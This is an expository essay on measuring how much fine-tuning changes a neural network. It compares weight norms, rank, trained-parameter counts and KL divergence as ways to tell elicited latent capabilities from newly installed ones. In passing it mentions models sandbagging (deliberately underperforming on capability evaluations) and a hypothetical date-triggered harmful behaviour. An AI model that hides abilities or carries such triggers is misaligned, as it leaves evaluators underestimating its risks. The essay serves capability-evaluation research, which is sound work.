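# Weight-space and function-space distance as measures of how little a neural network was changed

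## Why measure how little a network was changed

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a list of numbers called weights. A toy network with weights 3 and 4 might compute 3x + 4z from the inputs x and z, while a large language model has billions of weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further, usually on much less data and for a narrower purpose. If fine-tuning changes the toy network's weights from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), the network then computes 3.3x + 4.4z.

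The two broad ways to measure how much a network has changed are to compare its weights and to compare its behaviour. Weight-space distance treats each complete setting of the weights as a point and measures how far apart the old and new points are. Function-space distance measures how much the outputs differ, so two networks with the same input-output behaviour are the same point even if their weights differ. The two distances can give very different results, since some large changes to the weights leave every output the same and some small ones change the outputs a great deal. The choice between them matters when asking whether a network that can do something after fine-tuning could, in some sense, already do it before.

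### What fine-tuning fails to show

People who evaluate models for dangerous abilities want to know what a model can do, which may be more than it does when asked. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some "reasonable" prompt gets it to do so. They point to earlier work in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though the models could give better ones.

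Much depends on what counts as a "reasonable" prompt. For translating single French words into English, Greenblatt and colleagues accept a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator but reject one that contains a French-English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Another weakness of prompting is that failed prompts do not show that an ability is missing, since an untried prompt might work.

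*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how badly a model will score on a measure of risk in deployment, so an underestimate defeats the purpose. The post lists several reasons why a model might underperform when prompted, including deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), a leftover aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating what a human would write. Fine-tuning on the task can remove these obstacles, provided the model also underperforms on the training examples and training penalises it for doing so.

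So evaluators fine-tune, which can either elicit an ability the model already had in some form or install one it lacked. An evaluator who sees a score rise from 20% to 90% cannot tell from the rise alone which happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that the starting score does not help either, because a latent capability (one that present behaviour does not show) can look exactly like an absent one. When Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained models that were hiding their abilities, the hidden performance came back, but the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. Fine-tuning can easily install an ability if the task is simple enough. Redwood Research writes that "Probably even GPT-2 can be trained" to behave harmfully only when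 the date 2024 appears in the prompt. GPT-2 is a weak language model from 2019.

If success after any amount of fine-tuning counted as having a capability, almost every network would have almost every capability. This is the problem of trivial attribution, and it has a mathematical version. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) studies LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses few computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank change to each weight matrix. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows. A change with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, because the second row is twice the first, while a change with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2.

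Zeng and Lee prove that, under mild conditions, changes of this kind can turn any frozen, fully connected network into an exact copy of any smaller target network. A rank equal to the frozen network's width, multiplied by the target's depth and divided by the frozen network's depth, is enough. For example, changes of rank 50 can turn a frozen network 1,000 units wide and 20 layers deep into any one-layer network of the same width. For Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, a rank of half the embedding size (the length of the vector that represents each token) is enough to reach any target of equal size.

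The proof begins with networks that only multiply matrices. If each of 20 matrices may change by rank 50, their product may change by rank 1,000. In a network of width 1,000, that covers every direction, so the product can match the target exactly. Real networks also contain nonlinear units, which pass positive values and turn negative ones to zero. Zeng and Lee set the biases (constants added at each layer) high enough that the units in the intermediate layers stay on and behave linearly. For a target with several layers, they divide the frozen network into blocks and use each block to imitate one layer of the target.

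None of this requires the frozen network to perform well. The main assumption is that certain matrices are invertible, which holds even for randomly drawn weights. If any change of the permitted rank counted as small, an untrained network would count as having all the abilities of every smaller network.

Zeng and Lee claim only that suitable changes exist, and set aside whether training would find them. A low-rank change can also be large. Counting the parameters makes the result less surprising. A rank-50 change to a matrix 1,000 wide takes 2 × 1,000 × 50 = 100,000 numbers, so 20 such changes take 2 million, twice the million weights in the matrix of the one-layer target. The changes have enough parameters to encode the whole target network, so the frozen network does not have to contribute much.

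If the weights are public and anybody can fine-tune them, an installed ability does the same damage as an elicited one, but the two differ in how much data and computing power they require. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability with little of either, whereas they would face a higher and more predictable barrier to teaching a new one. An evaluator who cares only about these requirements still needs some measure of how much the network had to change.

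### The minimal-modification criterion

A natural repair is to keep fine-tuning as a tool and count only small changes. Write θ for the weights of a model M, θ′ for the weights after a change, D(θ, θ′) for the distance between them, and S(θ′) for the changed model's score on the target task, the task whose capability is in question. The minimal-modification criterion is then:

M has capability C if there is some θ′ with D(θ, θ′) ≤ d and S(θ′) ≥ s.

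In words, some change no larger than d raises the score to at least s. The score must come from questions not used in the fine-tuning, because otherwise a model that had only memorised the answers would pass.

The definition leaves the distance D, the budget d and the pass mark s open. With d at zero, a model has only the capabilities it already exhibits. With d unlimited, attribution becomes trivial again. Between these extremes, the result also depends on the pass mark. Suppose a change of size 0.5 raises a model's score to 60%, and reaching 90% takes a change of size 2. With d = 1, the model has the capability if s is 60% but lacks it if s is 90%. This dependence is acceptable as long as everyone reports the d and s they used.

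The choice of distance matters more than the choice of the budget d, because the distance determines how changes rank by size. Suppose that under some distance a model needs a smaller change to learn an invented language than to recover arithmetic it already knows. Then no value of d allows the arithmetic but excludes the invented language.

The criterion requires only that some θ′ within the budget score above the pass mark, so a single training run that finds one shows that the criterion holds. A failed run is only weak evidence against it because, as with prompts, the search may have missed a nearer θ′. Nobody can search billions of weights exhaustively, so in practice experiments give upper bounds on the smallest sufficient change.

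The criterion could be combined with a conditional account of capability. Philosophers since at least G. E. Moore have held that a person can do something if she would succeed were she to try. For a language model, "trying" can be defined by its behaviour alone. The model counts as trying to add if its answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording does. A model prompted to answer 57 to everything is not trying to add when it answers 57 to "23 + 34". The model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions such as the prompt and the sampling method, it reliably succeeds when it tries. A small fine-tuning might get a model to try without affecting whether its attempts succeed.

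However, if a model is identified by its weights and architecture, then a fine-tuned network is strictly a different model, and its success is indirect evidence about the original. The less fine-tuning it took, the better the evidence, which is roughly the idea behind the minimal-modification criterion.

Another remedy for trivial attribution, discussed by Redwood Research, is to train on tasks that differ from the test tasks, to elicit abilities without teaching them. But a model might underperform only on the test tasks, and then this training would not address the problem. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much information the model absorbs. They record the model's loss (its prediction error, in bits) on each training example just before it learns from that example, add these up, and subtract what the finished model would lose on equally many new examples. Losses of 2, 1 and 0.5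 bits, followed by a final test loss of 0.5 bits per example, give 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 bits of absorbed information. This allows for cases where one example is enough to select a skill the model already has. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single answer shows which is wanted. But the figure depends on the training algorithm, as Donoway and colleagues acknowledge, and a different learning rate can change it, whereas the distance between two given sets of weights does not depend on how training got from one to the other.

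### The distances in numbers

The weight norm is the length of the vector of weight changes, by default the Euclidean length. For example, if the weights move from (3, 4) to (3.3, 4.4), the change is (0.3, 0.4) and its length is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The relative norm divides this by the length of the original weights, which is 5 here, to give 10%. The relative norm makes networks of different sizes somewhat easier to compare.

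Rank is a different sort of measure because it counts independent directions and ignores length. A weight change with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, and it still has rank 1 after being multiplied by a million. A change with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has rank 2 even when it is multiplied by a millionth and hardly moves the weights.

In function space the usual measure is KL divergence. Many networks, language models included, assign probabilities to possible outputs. If P is the distribution after the change and Q the one before, then

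KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. For a network that used to give "yes" and "no" 50% each and now gives them 90% and 10%, this is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain the related quantity of cross-entropy as a code length: the average length of message needed to report outcomes that follow P with a code designed for Q. KL divergence is the part of that length due to using the wrong code. The order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict mathematical sense, and anyone who quotes a figure should give the direction.

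The comparison so far covers one input. To compare whole networks, one averages the difference between the outputs before and after over a chosen set of inputs, called reference data, so choosing the reference data is part of choosing the distance. If the network above has a second reference input on which nothing changed, the average falls to 0.18 nats. An average can hide a large change on a few inputs. For example, a shift of 5 nats on one input in a thousand, with none elsewhere, gives an average of 0.005 nats. And if the reference data contain nothing like the target task, the average may not reflect a newly installed ability at all.

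### Three tests for a distance

A good distance measure should give a large value when fine-tuning installs an ability the network didn't already have. For example, fine-tuning can teach a network to translate new sentences in an invented language with 5,000 made-up words, which the network cannot have known beforehand. If the measure still counts the necessary change as small, attribution becomes trivial again, because we would attribute the ability to the original network even though fine-tuning installed it.

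The test should also accept latent abilities, since a budget of zero would reject everything that fine-tuning brings out. Researchers can build cases where they know an ability is latent, such as password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The same budget has to work for both kinds of case, so the distance must be smaller for changes that suffice to bring out latent abilities than for changes that install new ones. Many real cases lie in between, such as a model fluent in Spanish that picks up Portuguese from a few hundred sentences, and it seems fair to judge a distance on the clear cases.

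The remaining test is invariance. The criterion should give the same result before and after a function-preserving transformation, which changes a network's weights but leaves every output the same. Examples include swapping two hidden units along with all their connections and, in many networks, scaling one layer up and the next one down. Both versions of the network answer every prompt identically, so it would be odd if one could speak French and the other could not. A difference in the result would seem to reflect the choice of weights used to represent the function.

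This last test is disputed. Two networks with identical outputs may respond differently to further training, and the minimal-modification criterion is about what a network does after a change. Someone who counts what a network would readily learn as part of its capability can treat a difference in weights as a real difference in capability, and will not want a distance that ignores it. The opposing view is that capability belongs to the input-output behaviour and ease of training is a separate property.

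The definition that Greenblatt and colleagues use, which is based on reasonable prompts, automatically passes the invariance test because two networks with the same outputs respond identically to every prompt. They accept that it leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit and that people with access to the weights could exploit. This omission may be tolerable for a model that users can only prompt, but it is harder to accept for a model whose weights anyone can download.

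## Training only a few weights as a sign of a capability already present

The minimal-modification criterion needs a distance D, and the most direct choice is to measure it on the weights. The reasoning is that if a very small change to the weights makes a model perform a task, the model must already have had most of what the task requires, because the change was too small to supply it.

This reasoning is strongest when a "small" change is one to only a few weights. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, so 100 weights hold 1,600 bits. If an experimenter picks the 100 weights without looking at the task, training can reach at most 2^1,600 different networks, whatever the data. Specifying one dictionary for the invented language of 5,000 made-up words takes about 54,000 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 5,000 × 4,999 × … × 1 ways to pair those words with 5,000 English ones. For nearly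 all such languages, no setting of the 100 weights gives a network that translates correctly. The experimenter would have to train at least 3,400 weights, even if training could use every bit of them. If a network performs a task that takes this much information to specify after a change to only 100 weights, the rest of the information must have been in its original weights.

The argument is weaker for abilities that take few bits to specify. A cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places has only 25 keys, so a single weight can store the key. Suppose a model can shift letters by any stated number but does not know which number a certain cipher uses. Training one weight then lets it decode messages it could not decode before. One could call this ability new, since the key was missing, or latent, since everything except the key was there. The date-triggered misbehaviour that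 Redwood Research thinks GPT-2 could learn also takes few bits to specify, and most people would say that training installed it.

Work on elicitation mostly leaves the corresponding claim about the norm implicit, and the nearest explicit versions limit the number of trained weights. Researchers in formal verification, who use solvers to prove that a network meets a requirement, studied a related problem some years earlier. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (2020) and *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) look for the smallest change to a network's weights that makes it meet a requirement. Both papers aim to repair faults, and neither draws conclusions about what the network could already do. A solver can in principle prove that no smaller change would work, which a training run cannot, but such proofs are impractical for networks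 the size of a language model.

### From ten weights to ten thousand

The main experiment of this kind is *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It treats elicitation as fine-tuning under a limit on information, and sets the limit by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. The result is the share of the performance gap that this limited training recovers:

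R(n) = (score with n trained weights − score before fine-tuning) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning)

For example, if a model scores 20% before fine-tuning, 80% after full fine-tuning and 50% after training only 100 weights, then training those 100 weights produces half the improvement of full fine-tuning.

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The usual parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods train several orders of magnitude more than 100 parameters. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families. It also held for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and when models could use more computing power to answer.

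Because the weights are chosen at random, and a better choice might need fewer, each result is an upper bound on the smallest sufficient number of weights, as with any search under the minimal-modification criterion. A random choice also carries no information about the task. There are about 2^2,800 ways to choose 100 weights out of 8 billion, so an experimenter who chose them to suit the task could put more information into the choice than the weights themselves can hold.

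The recovered share follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. With the number of weights on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

R(n) = 1 / (1 + (n₀/n)^k),

where n₀ is the number of weights that recovers half the gap and k sets the steepness. As an illustration, a curve that passes through 50% at 100 weights and 95% at 10,000 has k ≈ 0.64. It gives about 19% at 10 weights and 81% at 1,000. A curve like this rises smoothly and has no kink where elicitation stops and teaching begins, so anyone who wants to set the budget d has to find it some other way.

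The paper explains the result with a simplified picture in which each trained weight helps encode access to knowledge the model already has. Fine-tuning a few weights is then like supplying a library call number. Twenty bits are enough to pick out one book among a million, even if the book contains far more than 20 bits.

The recovered share does not show how large the gap was, so recovering half of a 2-point gap gets the same score as recovering half of a 60-point gap. Part of the gap may also come from the format of the answers. Suppose a model scores 5% on a four-option test because it rambles instead of naming an option, and full fine-tuning brings it to 75%. A model that has learned only to name an option would score 25% by guessing, which recovers 29% of the gap without any knowledge of the subject. Donoway and colleagues point out that models learn formats quickly because a format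 contains little information, and recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer numbers in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer was right. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised its score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

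The gain depends partly on the set-up. In a second group of runs, which trained on harder problems, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, 91.8% after training 13 numbers, and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. In the first set-up, the model started at 76% on the same test, which suggests that much of the 15-point gain there came from answering in the expected way and not from better mathematics. The harder tests leave more room for improvement. Across six tests, the average rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 numbers produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning.

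Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, did much worse. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120, and needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution mixes useful reasoning with incidental wording, and the model has to absorb both. A reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so a training run with 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data supplies at most 90,000 bits of reward. The smaller figure from reinforcement learning is the better estimate for the minimal-modification criterion, since an evaluator who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how much the model had to change.

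Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already stored the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. A comparison between model families gives this some support, since Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance. When both had about 3 billion weights and 100 trained numbers, Qwen scored 74% and Llama 60%. Qwen may have seen similar problems before fine-tuning. If so, the count of trained numbers reflected what the model had already learned, as expected under the weight-space proposal. But the two families also differ in architecture and in other parts of their training. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers too, perhaps because they had already learned more, or just because each number acted on more of the network.

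### What happens when the ability is missing

These experiments show that training a few weights is enough for tasks the models could already partly do, but they do not show that it fails when the ability is missing. The decisive control would train the same number of weights on a task the model cannot do, such as translating the invented language, or in an untrained network. If 100 weights recovered half the gap there as well, the original result would be weak evidence of latent abilities. Morris and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they say that their findings are limited to mathematics. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* claims only "a potential route to distinguish elicitation from teaching".

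Image recognition provides one reason to want the control. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes training ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, through a much smaller set of numbers that control the weights through a fixed random map. The midpoint of the transition from failed to successful training came at about 6,000 numbers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and at 10,752 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. If a network like this starts from random weights, it has no latent ability to recognise the pictures, yet several thousand numbers are enough to train it. The same range recovers 95% of the gap in language models. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and because the image network's numbers control every weight, whereas the language model results come from training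 a few weights directly. Still, it means that training only several thousand weights may not rule out new abilities. The results with 10 to 100 weights are better evidence of latent ability because they are far below this range.

An experiment by Donoway and colleagues comes closer to the control, although it measures bits of absorbed information instead of counting weights. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information the model needed for a task that uses the skill. Teaching the skill beforehand reduced the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. Because they had taught the skill themselves, they did not have to guess whether it was latent. When they shuffled the answers at random, leaving nothing general to learn, the measured information fell to nearly zero. These results support the idea that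 a model needs less from fine-tuning when it already has the relevant skill. They do not show that a particular number of weights separates models that have the skill from models that lack it.

### Few weights, low rank and small norm

So far "small" has meant few trained weights, but a change can also be small because it has low rank or a small norm. These can come apart completely, as some changes to a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns show:

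| Change to the matrix | Weights moved | Rank | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight moves by 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Each weight on the diagonal moves by 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| Every weight moves up by 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Every weight moves by 0.001, up or down at random | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (almost certainly) | 1 |

Changing k weights produces a change of rank at most k, but this is the only fixed relationship between the number of weights changed, the rank of the change and its norm. A low-rank change can still alter many weights, and neither the number of weights changed nor the rank limits the norm.

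The 13-parameter result needs one more distinction, because Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers but moved far more than 13 weights. Their method changes each chosen weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

Here U, Σ and V describe the few directions along which W acts most strongly (two, in the main experiments), and the P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the v's, which many weight matrices share. The change to each matrix therefore has rank at most 2, but almost any of its weights can move, and by any distance. The argument from information still applies, because it depends on how many numbers training can adjust, not on how many weights move as a result. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each can specify at most 2^208 networks.

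Low rank gives a much looser limit on information. Even at rank 1, LoRA on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trains about 3 million numbers, which can hold 48 million bits. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* observes that LoRA has enough capacity for datasets of typical fine-tuning size, but falls short on very large ones that resemble a model's original training. So LoRA may match full fine-tuning because the dataset was small enough to fit, whether or not the model already had the ability. Similar performance also doesn't mean that the two methods change the weights in similar ways. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that they produce weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions, which break a matrix down into the directions it acts along and its strength in each.

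In practice, a small norm does not limit how much information a change to the weights can carry. In the last row of the table, a million weights each move up or down by 0.001. The norm of the change is 1, but the pattern of ups and downs can carry a million bits, about 18 times what the invented dictionary requires. Someone who cites a small norm as evidence of a latent ability therefore cannot argue that the change could not carry enough information to add a new ability.

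A small change to a network's weights can change its behavior a lot, and how much depends on the size of the network. Suppose that each of N weights affects some output by g per unit of movement. If all of them move by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by about Ngε, while the norm of the change is only ε√N. Each unit of norm thus raises the output by g√N, and for a network with a billion weights √N is over 30,000. Unless g is correspondingly small, a change with a small norm can have a large effect. In very wide networks, such a change can even be enough to give the network a new function. The norm also depends on how the weights are scaled.

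### From weights to bits

The number of trained weights limits how much information training can add, but it does not measure how much training did add. In 2026 this line of research turned to excess description length, the measure of absorbed information introduced above. According to Donoway and colleagues, restricted fine-tuning starts to fall well behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when it elicits an ability, and at 1 bit or more when it teaches one. Suppose a latent ability requires 100 bits and a new one 10,000. At 0.01 bits per weight for the latent ability and 1 bit per weight for the new one, both need 10,000 trained weights, although the new ability takes a hundred times as much information. *Bits That Count*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching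 to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits from a single example are often enough to elicit much of what a model can do. As the dataset grows, the amount absorbed per example falls steadily in elicitation, but in teaching it can rise at first, because the model may need to learn several parts of a skill before it can apply any of it to new cases. The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet apply to the 13-parameter result, which used reinforcement learning.

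## Rescaled networks that behave the same at different distances

In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten, divide those of the next by ten, and leave every output the same. The weight norm of a given change in behaviour does not stay the same, which is the most direct objection to using it in the minimal-modification criterion. The smallest network that shows the problem has two weights and computes

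f(x) = w₂ · relu(w₁ · x),

where relu passes positive values and turns negative ones to zero. With both weights at 1, the network returns any positive x unchanged. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it multiplies x by ten and then by a tenth, which comes to the same thing. Call (1, 1) the balanced setting and (10, 0.1) the lopsided one. They compute the same function, yet they lie √(9² + 0.9²) ≈ 9.04 apart.

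Suppose the target task is to double the output. Any setting with positive weights whose product is 2 does this. The nearest such setting to the balanced one is about (1.41, 1.41), at a distance of 0.59. For the lopsided setting, raising w₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough, which is a distance of 0.10. With a budget of d = 0.3, the lopsided network therefore counts as having the capability and the balanced one does not, although they give the same output on every input. The criterion fails the invariance test. Further rescaling can make the distance as small as we like. For example, the setting (1,000, 0.001) also computes the same function and lies only 0.001 from one that doubles it.

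If ease of learning counts as part of capability, the two networks could be said to differ. Suppose gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 trains each of them to output 2 when x = 1. One step takes the lopsided network's output from 1 to 2.0002. The same step takes the balanced network's output to only 1.02, and it needs more than 100 steps to come within 1% of the target. But the extra distance is hardly a barrier, because anyone who has the balanced network can make it lopsided with two multiplications, after which it trains just as fast.

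### From flat minima to small changes

The objection comes from a debate about why trained networks do well on new data. One popular explanation was that training tends to end in flat minima, which are settings of the weights around which the loss rises only slowly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that most definitions of flatness cannot support this explanation, because rescaling the weights can make a minimum flatter or sharper without changing the function the network computes.

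Dinh and colleagues start from the fact that relu(αt) = α·relu(t) for any positive α. Multiplying the first layer by α and dividing the second by α therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, and they call the two settings observationally equivalent. In the two-weight network, the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² is zero at both the balanced and the lopsided setting. Its total curvature (the sum of its second derivatives in w₁ and in w₂) is w₁² + w₂² at these settings, which is 2 at the balanced one and 100.01 at the lopsided one. Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent version with arbitrarily large curvature. Another definition of flatness measures the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. That volume is always infinite, so all minima are equally flat by this definition.

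A third definition, ε-sharpness, carries over to capabilities almost unchanged. It depends on the highest loss within a distance ε of the minimum. Dinh and colleagues shrink the first layer until its length is ε and enlarge the second to compensate. Setting the first layer to zero is then a change of size ε, and the resulting network gives the same output for every input. The minimal-modification criterion also depends on the networks within a given distance, but it uses their best score on the target task instead of their highest loss.

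The same rescaling can therefore shrink the weight-space distance to a network with a new ability. Suppose that replacing a network's output layer W₂ with another matrix V would make it translate the invented language, and that V is 50 away from W₂. If we multiply the layer before it by 1,000 and divide the output layer by 1,000, the network computes the same function as before, but the replacement output layer is now V/1,000, which is only 0.05 away from W₂/1,000. In deeper networks, Dinh and colleagues give each layer its own factor and require only that the factors multiply to 1. We can then shrink every layer but one, so any change that leaves at least one layer alone can be made arbitrarily small.

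Other common designs allow the same rescaling. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) extends it to networks with biases, which must be scaled along with their layer's weights. It also points out that batch normalization, which standardises the values passing through a layer, cancels any rescaling of the weights just before it, so the next layer does not have to compensate. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) goes beyond relu to cover any unit whose output grows as a fixed power of its input. If a unit squares its positive inputs, for example, doubling its input weights requires dividing its output weight by four.

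### Dividing by the size of the weights

Using the relative norm over the whole network widens the gap between the two distances. Doubling the output is a relative change of 0.59/1.41, or 41%, from the balanced setting, and 0.10/10, or 1%, from the lopsided one. The relative distances therefore differ by a factor of about 41, compared with about six for the absolute distances.

Taking the relative norm separately for each layer works better. Raising w₂ from 1 to 2 and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 both change the second layer by 100%. In general, multiplying a whole layer by some factor multiplies any change to it by the same factor, so the relative norm stays the same.

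But each neuron can be rescaled by its own factor. In a network with two hidden neurons and output weights (1, 1), changing the output weights to (2, 1) doubles the contribution of neuron 1. The change has length 1 and the original weights have length 1.41, so the relative change is 0.71. If neuron 1 alone is first rescaled by multiplying its input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10, the output weights start at (0.1, 1). Doubling the contribution of neuron 1 then takes them to (0.2, 1), a relative change of only 0.10. The two versions compute the same function before the doubling and the same function after it.

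One could go further and divide the change in each weight by its original value. Rescaling multiplies a weight and its change by the same factor, so this ratio doesn't change when any neuron in any layer is rescaled. The drawback is that moving a weight from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as much as moving one from 1 to 2, and any move away from exactly zero counts as infinitely large.

Measures that ignore length work better here. Rescaling neurons doesn't alter the number of changed weights or the rank of the change, so the minimum number of weights that must change is the same in the balanced and lopsided versions of a network. Whether a training run finds a change that small can still depend on the scaling.

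### Reordering neurons and rewriting attention

Like rescaling, reordering the neurons in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function, because the next layer only adds up the neurons' contributions. For example, two neurons with input weights 3 and −3 and output weights 1 and 1 together compute 3|x|. Swapping them changes the input weights to −3 and 3, a distance of √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.49, and they still compute 3|x|. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,567 possible orders.

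*Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to favor comparing outputs over comparing weights, citing permutations and the fact that separate training runs can reach distant weights that behave alike. The paper removes the influence of some training data from an image network and compares the result with a network retrained without those data. The average KL divergence between the two networks is very small, at 0.0023 nats. The relative distance between their weights is unclear, because the text gives 0.032 and a table gives 1.41. If 1.41 is right, the weights are about as far apart as two unrelated vectors of the same length, since random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The paper does not test how much of the distance would disappear if the neurons were reordered.

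Permutations are a serious problem for comparing networks from separate training runs, but they don't affect the minimal-modification criterion. If someone reorders the neurons of the starting network, reordering every candidate θ′ in the same way preserves its function and its distance from the start, so the smallest sufficient change is the same. Rescaling does not preserve these distances, because it stretches weight space in some directions and shrinks it in others.

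Transformers have a further freedom in their attention layers, which compute how strongly each token draws on each of the others. An attention layer has several parts called heads. Each head multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and another's by a key matrix W_K, and takes the product of the results as the score for that pair:

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix S and W_K by the transposed inverse of S leaves the scores unchanged (*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, 2026). The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists a similar freedom between the value and output matrices, which carry the information that a token draws from the others, and notes that the order of the heads is also arbitrary. For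 a head of width 128, S has 16,384 entries, so the two freedoms together let 32,768 numbers vary in each head without changing its output.

If S is a rotation, it preserves distances and is as harmless to the criterion as a permutation. But S can also multiply all the queries by 10 while its counterpart divides all the keys by 10, as in the two-weight example but without a relu. This matters because many language models use smooth units, for which rescaling hidden neurons does not preserve the function exactly. Many also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, which restricts the choice of S but still permits plain rescaling.

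### Picking among the equivalent versions

If several weight settings compute the same function, one could measure the distance between every pair of equivalent versions of the two networks and keep the smallest. This works for permutations, at least in principle, because it amounts to finding the best match between the two networks' neurons.

The same idea has worked for measuring flatness. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the lowest curvature among all rescaled versions of a network. In the two-weight example, the curvature is w₁² + w₂². When the weights' product is 1, the lowest value is 2, reached when the two weights are equal.

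For distance, however, the lower limit is zero. From (α, 1/α), doubling the output by raising w₂ takes a change of 1/α, which shrinks toward zero as α grows. On a graph, the settings with product 1 and those with product 2 form two curves that get ever closer but never meet. In a network with several layers, one can scale down the first layer, replace it with almost no movement, scale it back up, and do the same with the next. If rescaling between steps doesn't count as movement, this turns any network into any other of the same shape with almost no total movement (leaving aside layers that are entirely zero). This is the problem of trivial attribution again, except that the rescaling, which takes the place of the invented dictionary, adds nothing to the measured change.

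*Quotient-Space Diffusion Models* (2026) treats points related by a symmetry as a single point, and requires the symmetry to leave lengths unchanged. Permutations and rotations meet this condition for Euclidean length, but rescalings do not.

Another option is to choose one version of each network and measure distance only between the chosen versions. In the two-weight example, this could be the version with |w₁| = |w₂|. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then become (1, 1), the doubled network becomes (1.41, 1.41), and the distance is always 0.59. This passes the invariance test, but so do other conventions that give different distances. For example, a neuron with two inputs might have input weights (1, 0) and output weight 1. One change could double its output, and another could make it respond to the other input by changing the input weights to (0, 1).

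| Version chosen | Size of doubling the output | Size of switching inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output weights have equal length | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| Input weights have length 1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Input weights have length 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.14 |

Switching inputs is a much smaller change than doubling the output under the last convention, but a larger one under the other two. Changing the budget cannot correct a wrong ranking, so anyone who picks a version has to defend the choice. One argument for the balanced version is that it has the smallest total Euclidean length of all the rescaled versions. But this supports the choice only if Euclidean length is already meaningful, which is in dispute.

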